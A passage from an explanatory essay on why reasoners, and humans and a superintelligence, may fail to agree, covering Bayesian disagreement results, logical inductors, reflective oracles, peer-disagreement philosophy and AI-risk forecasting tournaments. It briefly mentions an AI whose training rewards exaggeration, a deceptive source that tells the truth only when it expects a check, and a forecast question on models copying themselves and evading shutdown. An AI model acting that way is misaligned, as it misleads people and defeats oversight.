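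They also suggest a way to guarantee convergence for the infinite die, which is to specify any opinion about the first thousand faces and fill in the rest by a standard recipe. For other problems, they suggest making up data, working out the posterior and checking whether it looks sensible. A reasoner with more computing power could check far more cases, but it would have to be willing to change its prior when the posterior didn't look sensible, which an ideal Bayesian would not do.

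### Agreeing on the data but not on what they mean

People often care more about an underlying question than about what they will observe next. Economists, for example, study a policy to learn whether it works, not to predict what the next study will find. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that people who are even slightly unsure how to interpret the evidence can come to agree completely about what they will observe next and still disagree about the underlying question.

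Suppose Cara and Dan read the same endless series of studies, each of which finds either that a policy works or that it doesn't. (The numbers are invented, but the set-up follows one of the paper's examples.) Cara starts with a credence of 1/3 that the policy works, and Dan with 2/3. Cara is 99% sure that the share of studies giving the right answer will be within half a percentage point of 76%. Dan is 99% sure that it will be within half a percentage point of 74%. Each assigns the remaining 1% to the possibility that the studies are uninformative, in which case any share of positive findings is equally likely whether or not the policy works.

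Suppose that 76% of the studies find that the policy works. Cara expected this figure if it does work, so her credence rises to 0.9998. Dan expected either 74% or 26%. Once the record is long enough to exclude both, he concludes that the studies are uninformative, and his credence returns to 2/3. If the figure had been 74%, Dan would have become almost certain and Cara's credence would have returned to 1/3. At 50%, both would have returned to their priors. In the long run their credences stay at least about 1/3 apart whatever the studies find, even though they come to agree perfectly on how often future studies will be positive.

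Before seeing any evidence, two people can each be 99% sure that they will learn the truth and that the other won't. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this can happen however small the two people's doubts are about how to read the evidence. For any case in which both are sure how to read it, some way of adding a tiny doubt leaves them far apart in the end.

Dropping the doubt would have odd consequences too. Someone certain of the 76% figure who saw 60% positive findings in a million studies would become sure that the policy works, because of a record that was practically impossible on either hypothesis. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear programme. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence, and residue at three sites seems conclusive. But if inspectors found it in every building in the country, they would start to suspect their instruments.

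How much disagreement remains depends on the form of the doubt. If people think that large departures from the expected figure are extremely unlikely compared with small ones, as with a normal distribution, the disagreement vanishes as the doubt does. If the probability of large departures falls off more slowly, as with a Pareto distribution, some disagreement remains even as the doubt vanishes, though it can be very small. For one Pareto distribution, a formula in the paper gives a final gap of about 0.002 between two people who both start at 1/2 but expect figures of 76% and 74%. If they expected 90% and 60%, the gap would be about 0.26. The result is therefore more worrying for people who differ widely about how good the evidence is.

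Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that people with tiny doubts can agree closely for a long time before they diverge. After 100 studies, 76 of them positive, Cara and Dan would both have credences above 0.99. Dan would need about 20,000 studies to become confident that the figure wasn't 74% and for his credence to return to 2/3. No policy has that many studies, so in practice Cara and Dan would agree. Reasoners like them would diverge only if they had a huge amount of data.

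### When the same report pushes people apart

The same piece of evidence can also lead reasonable people to change their beliefs in opposite directions. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) credit the physicist E. T. Jaynes with the point that people may draw very different conclusions from the same data if they disagree about how the data relate to the hypotheses. They add that this can happen even when people agree on that relationship.

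In one of their examples, two doctors disagree about which of two diseases a patient has. A test shows high cholesterol, and each doctor becomes more confident in their original diagnosis. Both accept that high cholesterol points to disease 1 in patients with low blood sugar and to disease 2 in patients with high blood sugar. But they disagree about this patient's blood sugar, which nobody has measured.

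Jern and colleagues worked out when the same evidence can move people's beliefs in opposite directions, for cases with two hypotheses and at most one further unknown factor. If the factor can affect the evidence only through the hypothesis, people who agree on how everything is connected must move in the same direction. If it can affect the evidence in some other way, they may move in opposite directions. When Jern and colleagues chose the probabilities at random in three set-ups that allow this, people moved apart in 5% to 12% of trials, depending on the set-up. So real people who move in opposite directions aren't necessarily irrational, though moving apart isn't a sign that they are rational either.

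A source that might be lying is a simple case. Ann and Ben both have a credence of 0.5 in some claim. A source that reports on the claim is either reliable, with each report 90% likely to be right, or deceptive, with each report only 10% likely to be right. Ann has a credence of 0.9 that the source is reliable, and Ben has 0.1. The source then reports that the claim is true.

For Ann, the probability of this report if the claim is true is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the claim is false, it is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Since she started at 0.5, her new credence is 0.82. For Ben the two figures are reversed, so his new credence is 0.18.

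Suppose the source then issues endless further reports on the same claim, each with its own independent chance of error, and 90% of them support it. This record can arise only if the source is reliable and the claim is true, or the source is deceptive and the claim is false. Ann's odds on the claim therefore equal her odds that the source is reliable, which are 9 to 1, so she ends at 0.9. Ben ends at 0.1. Almost all of this movement comes at the start, since three favourable reports in a row already take Ann to 0.899.

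Ann and Ben both start by giving a favourable report from the source a probability of 1/2, and their predictions about the next report still match after each one they hear. Their opinions about the reports have merged before they hear any, but this doesn't help them agree on the claim.

*Rational Polarization* points out that standard Bayesians still can't predict which way their own opinions will move. Before the first report, Ann thinks she is equally likely to go up to 0.82 or down to 0.18. But she can predict that she and Ben will move apart, because he will go down to 0.18 if she goes up, and up to 0.82 if she goes down.

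To break the deadlock, Ann and Ben need evidence that doesn't depend on the disputed source. Suppose they check one of its reports on an unrelated question whose answer they both know, and the report is correct. A correct report is nine times as likely if the source is reliable than if it isn't, so Ann's credence in the original claim goes from 0.9 to 0.988 and Ben's goes from 0.1 to 0.5. A second correct report takes Ben to 0.9, and a third takes him to 0.988. The test only works if the source is equally honest about everything. A clever deceiver would tell the truth whenever it expected someone to check, so Ann and Ben should use questions that it can't recognise as tests.

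They could instead investigate the claim directly. If an instrument they both trust to be right 90% of the time supports the claim, their credences change exactly as much as they did after the first correct answer. They also learn about the source, because if the claim is true, the source has been telling the truth.

Consulting a second source of the same disputed kind would increase their disagreement. If Ann gives the second source a 0.9 chance of being reliable and Ben gives it 0.1, independently of whether the first source is reliable, and 90% of an endless series of its reports also support the claim, then Ann's probability for the claim moves to 0.988 and Ben's to 0.012.

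The deadlock also depends on an exact balance. If a deceptive source were right 11% of the time, it would support a false claim in 89% of its reports, and a long enough record could distinguish this from 90%. If the claim was true and the source reliable, Ben would need about 13,000 reports to reach a credence of 0.99. Even then, he would have to be sure of both percentages. If he doubted them, he could end up in Dan's position.

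### When no observation can decide

For Ann and Ben, the hypotheses "true claim, reliable source" and "false claim, deceptive source" give the same probability to every report, but other evidence can distinguish between these hypotheses. Some rival hypotheses, which philosophers call observationally equivalent, give the same probability to every possible observation.

The usual examples come from quantum mechanics. When a physicist measures an electron's spin, she may get "up" half the time and "down" half the time. According to the many-worlds interpretation, both results happen every time, in different branches of the universe. According to Bohmian mechanics, only one happens, and the electron's exact starting position, which she can't know in advance, determines which. On the usual assumptions, the two theories give the same probabilities for every experiment, though critics of many-worlds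 doubt that it can make sense of probability at all. Collapse theories are only nearly equivalent to these, because they add a random process to the basic equations that should cause tiny disturbances experimenters can look for.

Rules for reasoning about one's own place in the world raise a similar difficulty. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads and ten people if it lands tails, each in a separate room. You wake up in one of these rooms and know all this. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of whatever group exists, and the probability of heads is 1/2, because you would have woken up either way. Under the self-indication assumption, you also count your own existence as evidence that there are more people, and the probability of heads is 1/11.

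Learning more doesn't bring the two rules' answers closer together. You are ten times as likely to find yourself in room 1 if there is one room as if there are ten. If you learn that you are in room 1, the probability of heads becomes 10/11 under the first rule and 1/2 under the second. The odds on heads under the first rule are still ten times the odds under the second.

Repeating the experiment doesn't settle the matter either. In a thousand runs, about 500 people would wake up after heads and 5,000 after tails, so about 1/11 would have woken up after heads. Someone who answered 1/2 in the original case can accept this. She may say that a long series is sure to include people of both kinds, whereas a single toss decides how many people exist.

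More intelligence doesn't help reasoners agree on the odds between observationally equivalent hypotheses. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after an observation are the odds before it, multiplied by how much more probable the observation was on one hypothesis than on the other. If the hypotheses are observationally equivalent, that factor is always 1, so the odds stay where the prior put them. A superintelligence might calculate the factor more reliably than a person, but its odds wouldn't move either. Even if both used the universal prior, they wouldn't reach a common answer if they chose different programming languages to define it, because no evidence would reduce the effect of that choice.

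A more intelligent reasoner could discover that two hypotheses that seemed equivalent make different predictions. For decades physicists argued about whether particles carry hidden properties that fix the results of measurements in advance, and there seemed to be no way to test it. In 1964 John Bell proved that if such properties exist and no influence travels faster than light, the results of measurements on two distant particles can match only up to a certain limit. Experimenters have since found that the results exceed this limit. Bell made his discovery without any new observation, by finding a consequence of existing theories that others had missed. A superintelligence might be very good at finding such consequences.

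His result is compatible with many-worlds, and also with Bohmian mechanics, because Bohmian mechanics allows influences between distant particles. In the 1980s David Deutsch proposed a test of many-worlds against theories in which observation causes a collapse. An artificial observer running on a quantum computer would make a measurement, record that it had seen a definite result, and then have the measurement undone. Many-worlds and collapse theories predict different things about what happens next. Nobody can yet build such an observer, and the test would not distinguish many-worlds from Bohmian mechanics, because both make the same prediction.

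## Can reasoners with limited computation agree about what follows from what they know?

An ideal Bayesian would have learned nothing from Bell's proof, because it already knows every consequence of what it believes. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. Without it, two people with the same prior and the same evidence can disagree only because one has worked out more of the consequences.

### Knowing a number but not its factors

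Suppose a program multiplies two random 300-digit primes and prints the product, which ends in 1. Alice and Bob both see the product and are asked how likely it is that the smaller prime ends in 3. Primes this large end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and each possible ending for the smaller prime allows exactly one for the larger, so Alice says 1/4. Bob says 1, because his far more powerful computer has found the factors.

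Reasoners with limited computation would soon agree on the factors of a small number. To factor 8,051, for example, they can try small primes one by one, or notice that it is 90² − 7², which equals 83 × 97. But no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer factor a well-chosen 600-digit number within a lifetime.

An ideal Bayesian could never be in Alice's position. The laws of probability require a claim to be at least as probable as any claim that implies it, and a mathematical truth is implied by every claim. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction* (2016) that a perfect Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure of any true claim about a remote digit of π as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. They trace recognition of this problem to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

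Alice's 1/4 therefore breaks the laws of probability, and a bookmaker could profit from it. She would consider $25 a fair price for a bet that pays $100 if the prime ends in 3. If she sold him that bet, she would be certain to lose $75. But this bookmaker would have to know the factors, whereas a bookmaker could exploit credences of 0.75 and 0.30 in a claim and its denial without knowing whether the claim is true.

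*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, a reprint of a 1967 paper) opens with a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To obey the theory of personal probability fully, this person would have to calculate the digit, even if that cost more than the prize. Hacking wanted a theory for people who can't do this. On his approach, a person's credences have to respect an implication only once the person has worked it out.

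Relaxing the rule in this way permits Alice's credence of 1/4, but it also permits 0.99 from someone who has done no more work than she has. Garrabrant and colleagues object that the relaxed rule doesn't settle what anyone should believe before they have the proof. If almost any credence is permissible until then, rational reasoners have no particular reason to agree.

Treating the result of a computation as evidence doesn't make Aumann's theorem apply to reasoners with limited computation. Alice and Bob would need a shared prior over "states" in which the number has different factors, even though all but one of these states are impossible. Aumann's averages would still be equal if both followed the laws of probability exactly over these states, but that also takes a great deal of computation, which they don't have.

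### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a stricter standard than Hacking's that a computer can still meet. In their setup, a reasoner posts a price every day for each statement in a formal mathematical language. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents represents a credence of 0.3. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems, much as mathematicians might add machine-checked proofs to a database.

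Traders are computer programs that buy and sell shares at the posted prices. The time a trader spends planning its trades on day n may grow only as a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, and not as fast as 2ⁿ. On any day, we can value a trader's holdings under every assignment of "true" and "false" that the published theorems haven't yet ruled out. The trader exploits the reasoner if these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no such trader can exploit.

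For example, suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever and the proof appears on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day risks at most $5 before the proof appears and gains 50 cents every day afterwards. Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. If the theorems show that at least one of two statements is true, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy ten of each for $5, and together they must be worth at least $10.

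Traders' orders must also change gradually as prices change. Without this rule, a trader could exploit a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. By buying at any price below 50 cents and selling at any other price, the trader would make money whatever price the reasoner set. If the trader has to move gradually from buying to selling, there must be a price in between at which it does neither.

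Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor in the same way. Each day their algorithm takes a growing list of traders, caps each one's losses, and combines them into one trader. It then searches for prices at which this combined trader can make at most a negligible profit.

A logical inductor's prices must converge, because otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The price of every provable statement approaches $1, because if it stayed at 95 cents after the proof appeared, a trader could buy a share every day and gain 5 cents on each. The price of every refutable statement approaches $0 for the same reason.

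If the axioms can neither prove nor refute a statement, its price settles strictly between $0 and $1. Suppose the price sank towards zero instead. A trader with $1 could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 but would own more and more shares, and each share might still be worth $1 because nobody can refute the statement.

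Logical inductors can also find patterns long before anyone has proved them. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists. Running the program on a particular input would prove the claim for that input, but might take centuries. For all large enough n, a logical inductor will give the claim about input n a high credence by day n, without waiting for the program to finish. If it can't find any pattern in the remote digits of π, it will learn to give a credence of about 10% to the claim that a given one is a 7. Over a long series of products like Alice's, the same kind of reasoning supports her credence of 1/4 rather than 0.99.

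Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their algorithm is impractical. It uses resources inefficiently and has no way to decide which questions are worth thinking about.

### What two logical inductors must agree on

Suppose Alice and Bob are different logical inductors that start from the same axioms. They will come to agree about every statement the axioms prove or refute, even if their initial probabilities are far apart. If neither can find a pattern in the digits of π, they will also both assign a probability of about 10% to a distant digit being 7.

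Alice and Bob need not agree about statements that their axioms neither prove nor refute. The continuum hypothesis, for example, is the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, can neither prove nor refute it. Alice's and Bob's credences in the hypothesis will each settle somewhere between 0 and 1, but the definition of a logical inductor doesn't require them to settle at the same number.

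Suppose the formal language includes a claim that a certain coin landed heads, and the axioms don't mention the coin. If Alice's credence in heads settles at 0.3, we can swap "heads" and "tails" throughout her calculations. The result is another logical inductor, whose credence in heads settles at 0.7. No trader can exploit either of them. So logical inductors still have the freedom that ideal Bayesians have in choosing their priors, but not on questions that a proof can settle.

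Some unprovable statements are true. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is false, checking the even numbers one by one will eventually turn up a counterexample, so the axioms can refute it. The conjecture must therefore be true if the axioms can neither prove nor refute it. Even then, Alice and Bob would never become certain of it, and their credences might differ.

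Even when logical inductors must eventually agree, no deadline holds for all of them. Changing a logical inductor's credences on a finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of ruining all its beliefs on day 23. So for any deadline, there are two logical inductors that still disagree about "1 + 1 = 2" when it arrives, because one has had credence 0 and the other credence 1 every day until then.

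Examining one particular inductor doesn't help much either. Suppose a program could take any statement and any small number ε, and calculate a deadline after which the price would stay above 1 − ε if the statement was provable. We could then run two searches side by side, one for a proof and one for a day after the deadline when the price was 1 − ε or lower, trying smaller and smaller values of ε. If the statement is provable, only the first search can succeed. If it isn't, its price settles below $1, so the second search will succeed. We would therefore learn whether the statement was provable. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine this for every statement of arithmetic, so no program can calculate all the deadlines.

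A particular pair may agree much sooner. Two copies of the same program agree about everything from the first day, including their mistakes.

### Disagreeing about each other's errors

Most real disagreements mix logical uncertainty with uncertainty about the world, because people have different private evidence and also make mistakes in reasoning about it. In *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, Hanson (2003) asks what such people commit themselves to when they openly disagree. His "Bayesian wannabes" share a prior and want to be ideal Bayesians, but they lack the computation.

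The idea builds on Aumann's proof. Think of each wannabe's estimate as the one an ideal Bayesian would have reached from the same private evidence, plus an error. Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's credence in some claim is 0.7 and Bob's is 0.4, and let S again be the set of states the ant can reach. By Aumann's argument, the ideal estimates from Alice's evidence and the ideal estimates from Bob's have the same average over S. Call this average m. Then

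Alice's average error = 0.7 − m, Bob's average error = 0.4 − m.

The difference is 0.3, which is their entire disagreement. If m is 0.5, Alice's estimates are on average 0.2 too high and Bob's are 0.1 too low.

Neither of them knows m. If Alice thought her estimates in this situation were too high on average, she ought to lower them. So if she is consistent, she must think her average error is zero and Bob's is −0.3. Bob must think his own is zero and hers is +0.3. They now disagree about Alice's average error by as much as they disagreed about the original claim.

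Her average error, however, is the same in every state in S. It depends on the prior and on how she reasons, so private evidence about which of those states is true is irrelevant to it. According to Hanson, the two also agree that one party's estimate of this error is the same in every state. He concludes that disagreements between wannabes are not fundamentally about information.

If a person shared a prior with a superintelligent AI and kept her probability for a claim at 0.4 after learning that the AI's was 0.7, she would have to believe that the AI's estimates in such situations were 0.3 too high on average. She might be right, for example if its training had rewarded exaggeration. But she couldn't defend that belief just by citing facts about the case that only she knew.

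The result doesn't help anyone find out who is mistaken, because calculating an average error may be harder than answering the original question. The result also requires the reasoners to have a common prior.

### Reasoners who model each other

To judge someone else's errors, a reasoner needs some model of how that person thinks. Aaronson worries that two n-bit brains couldn't hold every possible state of both, and he connects this with Gödel's and Turing's arguments about systems that describe themselves. But he suggests that the levels of "what she thinks he thinks" soon get simpler. Alice may have little idea which evidence shaped Bob's opinions about the world, but she probably has a good idea what shaped any opinions he has about her opinions about his opinions.

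More memory wouldn't remove every obstacle. If Alice and Bob each predict the other by simulation, Alice's simulation contains a Bob who is simulating an Alice, and so on without end. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) points out that a perfect method of prediction would lead to a paradox even without simulation, because a program could use it to predict its own output and then return the opposite.

This may also prevent opinions from merging, since a reasoner's opinions are guaranteed to merge with the truth only if the truth is on its list of hypotheses. When the world contains another Bayesian, the list has to include a correct description of that Bayesian's behaviour. Suppose Alice and Bob each consider every hypothesis that a computer program could generate. No computer program can carry out exact Bayesian reasoning over all of these, so neither has a correct description of the other on their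 list. The same problem arises again if both are given more powerful machines and correspondingly longer lists.

A reasoner's prior contains a "grain of truth" if it gives positive probability to what the other reasoners will actually do. The grain of truth problem is to find a broad list of hypotheses that includes the behavior of Bayesians who reason with that same list. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein solved it in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016).

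Their solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers programs' queries about one another. A program can query whether some program M returns 1 with a probability above p, even if M also queries the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

The random answers remove the paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 with a probability above 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would answer yes and the program would always return 0. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would answer no and the program would always return 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly 1/2, and the oracle must answer yes half the time. Similarly, a rock-paper-scissors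 player who chooses at random can stay unpredictable to an opponent who understands the game perfectly.

With such an oracle, the list can contain every environment that a program consulting the oracle could generate. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that some of these environments contain other equally powerful Bayesians who reason over the same list. Each reasoner's prior therefore contains a grain of truth about the others.

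No real computer can be a reflective oracle, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that a program can approach one by revising its guesses forever. The guesses converge on the oracle's answers, though the program can't in general compute how close they are. They proved this for programs with two possible outputs, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the result to programs with more. Logical inductors have the same weakness, since there is no usable bound on how long their credences take to approach their final values.

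The solution also assumes that everyone consults the same oracle, but more than one oracle is possible. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will return 1 with a probability above 1/2, and this time returns 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Either answer would be correct. Similarly, two friends who each want to go to whichever café the other will choose could both end up at either one. Reasoners with different oracles could make different predictions about such cases, so assuming a shared oracle serves part of the same purpose as assuming a shared prior in Aumann's theorem.

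Humans and superintelligences would not be equally powerful. A superintelligence might have a fairly detailed model of a person among its hypotheses, while the person could have only a rough model of the superintelligence.

### What more computation would change

A superintelligence could get much further than a person with problems like Alice's, though not by brute force. Factoring a 600-digit number by trying every possible divisor up to its square root would take about 10^300 divisions. A machine that had done 10^18 divisions a second since the Big Bang would have completed only about 4 × 10^35. Better methods exist, and in 1994 Peter Shor found one that would be fast on a large quantum computer. Nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't factor quickly, so a superintelligence might discover a way to do it on those too.

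For some other problems, mathematicians have proved that no fast method exists. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved this for a version of chess played on a board of any size. The time needed to work out which side can force a win from any given position must grow exponentially as the board gets bigger. Faster hardware helps little, because if the time doubles with each unit of size, a computer a million times faster can handle problems only about twenty units larger.

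Other problems are undecidable, which means that no program can solve every case, however long it runs. The best known is determining whether a given program will ever stop. If some program could always do this, we could write a second program that used the first to predict whether the second would stop and then did the opposite, so the prediction would be wrong. A superintelligence running on a computer is also a program, so the proof applies to it.

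A superintelligence could still work out whether many individual programs eventually stop. In 2024 an online collaboration finished proving which Turing machines with two symbols and up to five states stop. The longest-running one that stops takes 47,176,870 steps. A superintelligence might do the same for six states, but no single method can work for every number of states.

Even a provable statement may have no proof short enough to write out. No computable function of a theorem's length can limit the length of its shortest proof. If one could, we could test whether any statement was provable by searching every proof up to the limit, and no algorithm can do that for all statements. So some fairly short theorems have no proof that would fit in the observable universe. Stronger axioms can sometimes make a proof much shorter, but a human and a superintelligence would then have to agree on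 the axioms.

A human and a superintelligence are most likely to differ about questions that only the superintelligence can answer, as Alice and Bob did about the factors. The further ahead the superintelligence is, the more such questions there are, so more computation for one side doesn't always bring the two closer. They will agree about a digit of π that both can easily calculate, and if the digit is too remote for either, both should give a 10% credence to its being a 7. Bob can give Alice the two primes to multiply, but many long computations don't produce anything so easy to check.

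## How do people respond to informed disagreement?

In 2007 the philosopher David Christensen described two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One works out that each share is $43, and the other gets $45. They have seen the same bill and are equally good at arithmetic. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers, and are divided over what peers should do when they find that they disagree.

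### What peers should do

Christensen and Adam Elga defend the conciliatory view. *Conciliation and Peer-Demotion in the Epistemology of Disagreement* (2012) describes conciliation as moving towards a peer's opinion in proportion to one's trust in that peer.

Suppose each friend independently gets such sums right 90% of the time, and they never make the same mistake. The chance that only the first friend is right is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the chance is the same for the second. The chance that both are wrong is 0.01. These are the only cases in which their answers differ, so once they know they disagree, each answer has a probability of 0.09 / 0.19, or about 0.47, of being right. If the second friend got only 60% of sums right, the first could keep a credence of about 0.78 in her own answer.

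Elga adds that she must judge her friend's reliability without relying on the disputed sum. Otherwise she could count every disagreement as her friend's mistake and conclude she was the better calculator without ever checking an answer.

On the steadfast view, at least some people may keep their opinion despite the disagreement. Thomas Kelly argued in 2005 that what people should believe depends on what their evidence supports. If the bill does come to $43 each, the friend who got $43 has a good reason for her answer, and the friend who miscalculated doesn't. Kelly later accepted that the disagreement is evidence too, but only part of the total. He objects that conciliation would make it too easy to be reasonable, because two people who both misread their evidence and arrived at probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 could make their beliefs rational just by meeting at 0.8.

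That is a good objection to treating any compromise as rational. But Kelly's view is hard to apply, because the friend who got $45 is just as sure that he read the bill correctly.

On harder questions, who counts as a peer is often unclear. Elga discusses Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and many related matters. If Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of those matters, she has no reason to consider Beth equally likely to be right about abortion, so under the conciliatory view she can keep her opinion. This makes the view easier to accept, but it also means that people with the deepest disagreements have to revise their opinions the least.

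Critics also argue that the conciliatory view undermines itself. Kelly seems as able and well informed as Elga and Christensen, so by their own standard they should become less confident that conciliation is right. Elga replied in 2010 that a basic rule for forming beliefs has to exempt itself. He compared it to a consumer magazine that also rates other consumer magazines. Such a magazine can't coherently recommend following a rival whose advice about toasters conflicts with its own. Bayes' rule has the same feature, since an ideal Bayesian never updates towards a different way of updating.

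Christensen makes no exception for conciliationism. He accepts that a correct rule can sometimes give people grounds to doubt it, just as someone who learns that she may have taken a mind-altering drug should doubt even a correct proof. This avoids special pleading, but it leaves conciliationists unsure how to respond to disagreement as long as other philosophers dispute their view. Weintraub, in *Who's Afraid of Disagreement about Disagreement?*, points out that many other views about disagreement face the same problem to some extent, so the problem isn't a decisive reason to be steadfast.

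### How people use other people's estimates

Psychologists usually study simpler cases, in which someone gives an estimate and then sees another person's. In an experiment Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger published in 2000, participants estimated the dates of historical events, saw someone else's estimates and then gave final answers. In experiments like this, people typically move about 30% of the way towards the other estimate.

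When someone who is about as accurate as they are disagrees with them, people would usually do better to move halfway toward that person's estimate. Suppose an event happened in 1850 and two people guess 1830 and 1880. Their errors are 20 and 30 years, but the average of their guesses, 1855, is only 5 years out. Moving less than halfway can still give most of the benefit. If the two people are equally accurate and their errors are independent, going halfway cuts the expected squared error by 50%, and going 30% of the way cuts it by 42%.

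Responses also vary widely around the average. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick reported in 2009 that people often kept their own estimate unchanged, and also often averaged it with the other person's.

Structured exchange can bring experts' answers much closer together. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer a question anonymously, receive feedback drawn from the group's answers, and then answer again. In an early trial, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. The organisers passed on facts and considerations that the experts had raised, and after five rounds the answers were within a factor of three. Nobody could check the answers, so the trial did not show that they had become more accurate.

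### Two attempts to agree about AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar with threats to humanity's survival. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 people deliberated in four stages over four months. Some were experts on particular risks, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. The institute gave participants incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved others' forecasts.

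AI experts and superforecasters didn't persuade each other much about AI, and their forecasts stayed far apart. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this explanation in April and May 2023. They recruited eleven sceptics about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about it, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field.

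Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on an online forum and had one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which each person tried to summarise the other's view. They all estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

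| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but the concerned group's median odds were still about 210 times the sceptics' at the end, down from about 330 times at the start.

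Even that small convergence may not have come from the discussion. GPT-4 had come out just before the project began, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments or the public had begun to take AI more seriously. All 22 people took part in the discussions, so there was no comparison group to show how far they would have moved without them.

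Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the two groups kept disagreeing. In a survey afterwards, each group summarised the other's best arguments much as the other group would have. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

Scholars may find it easier to reduce their disagreements when they can run an experiment together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had completed joint projects with opponents. About 34% said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Often the two sides learned when each theory held, and neither theory was shown to be right in every case. But the sample left out anyone who had abandoned a project, so these figures probably overstate how successful such projects are.

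### Which questions explain the gap

Participants in the AI project also looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their estimates of the risk. They and the organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising.

The best question for bringing sceptics and concerned participants closer together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a test environment. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. For a typical pair of opponents, who started at 0.2% and 22.9%, learning the answer would on average remove only about 5% of their disagreement, or roughly one percentage point.

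Most of this convergence would come from METR not finding such abilities, in which case the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to about 23%. If METR did find them, which sceptics thought very unlikely, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

Some evidence would divide even people on the same side. Ten participants said they would raise their estimate of the risk if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, eight said they would lower it, and four said such growth would make no difference. Each side included people who would raise their estimate and people who would lower it. Some thought the growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would be a sign of dangerous AI to come.

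Disagreement about timing explains more of the gap. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause at least one of several disasters over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being, was 30%, close to the concerned group's 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, whereas the sceptics' median date was 2450.

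People who agree so closely about the next thousand years could still want very different policies now. The sceptics also doubted that AI systems would develop goals that gave them a reason to kill everyone, so timing doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

### What later events have settled

Most of the cruxes have a 2030 deadline. A "no" on the METR question would do the most to bring the groups together, but it can't come before then.

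By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's questions. Its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities both groups had assigned to the results AI models achieved on three benchmarks.

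| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

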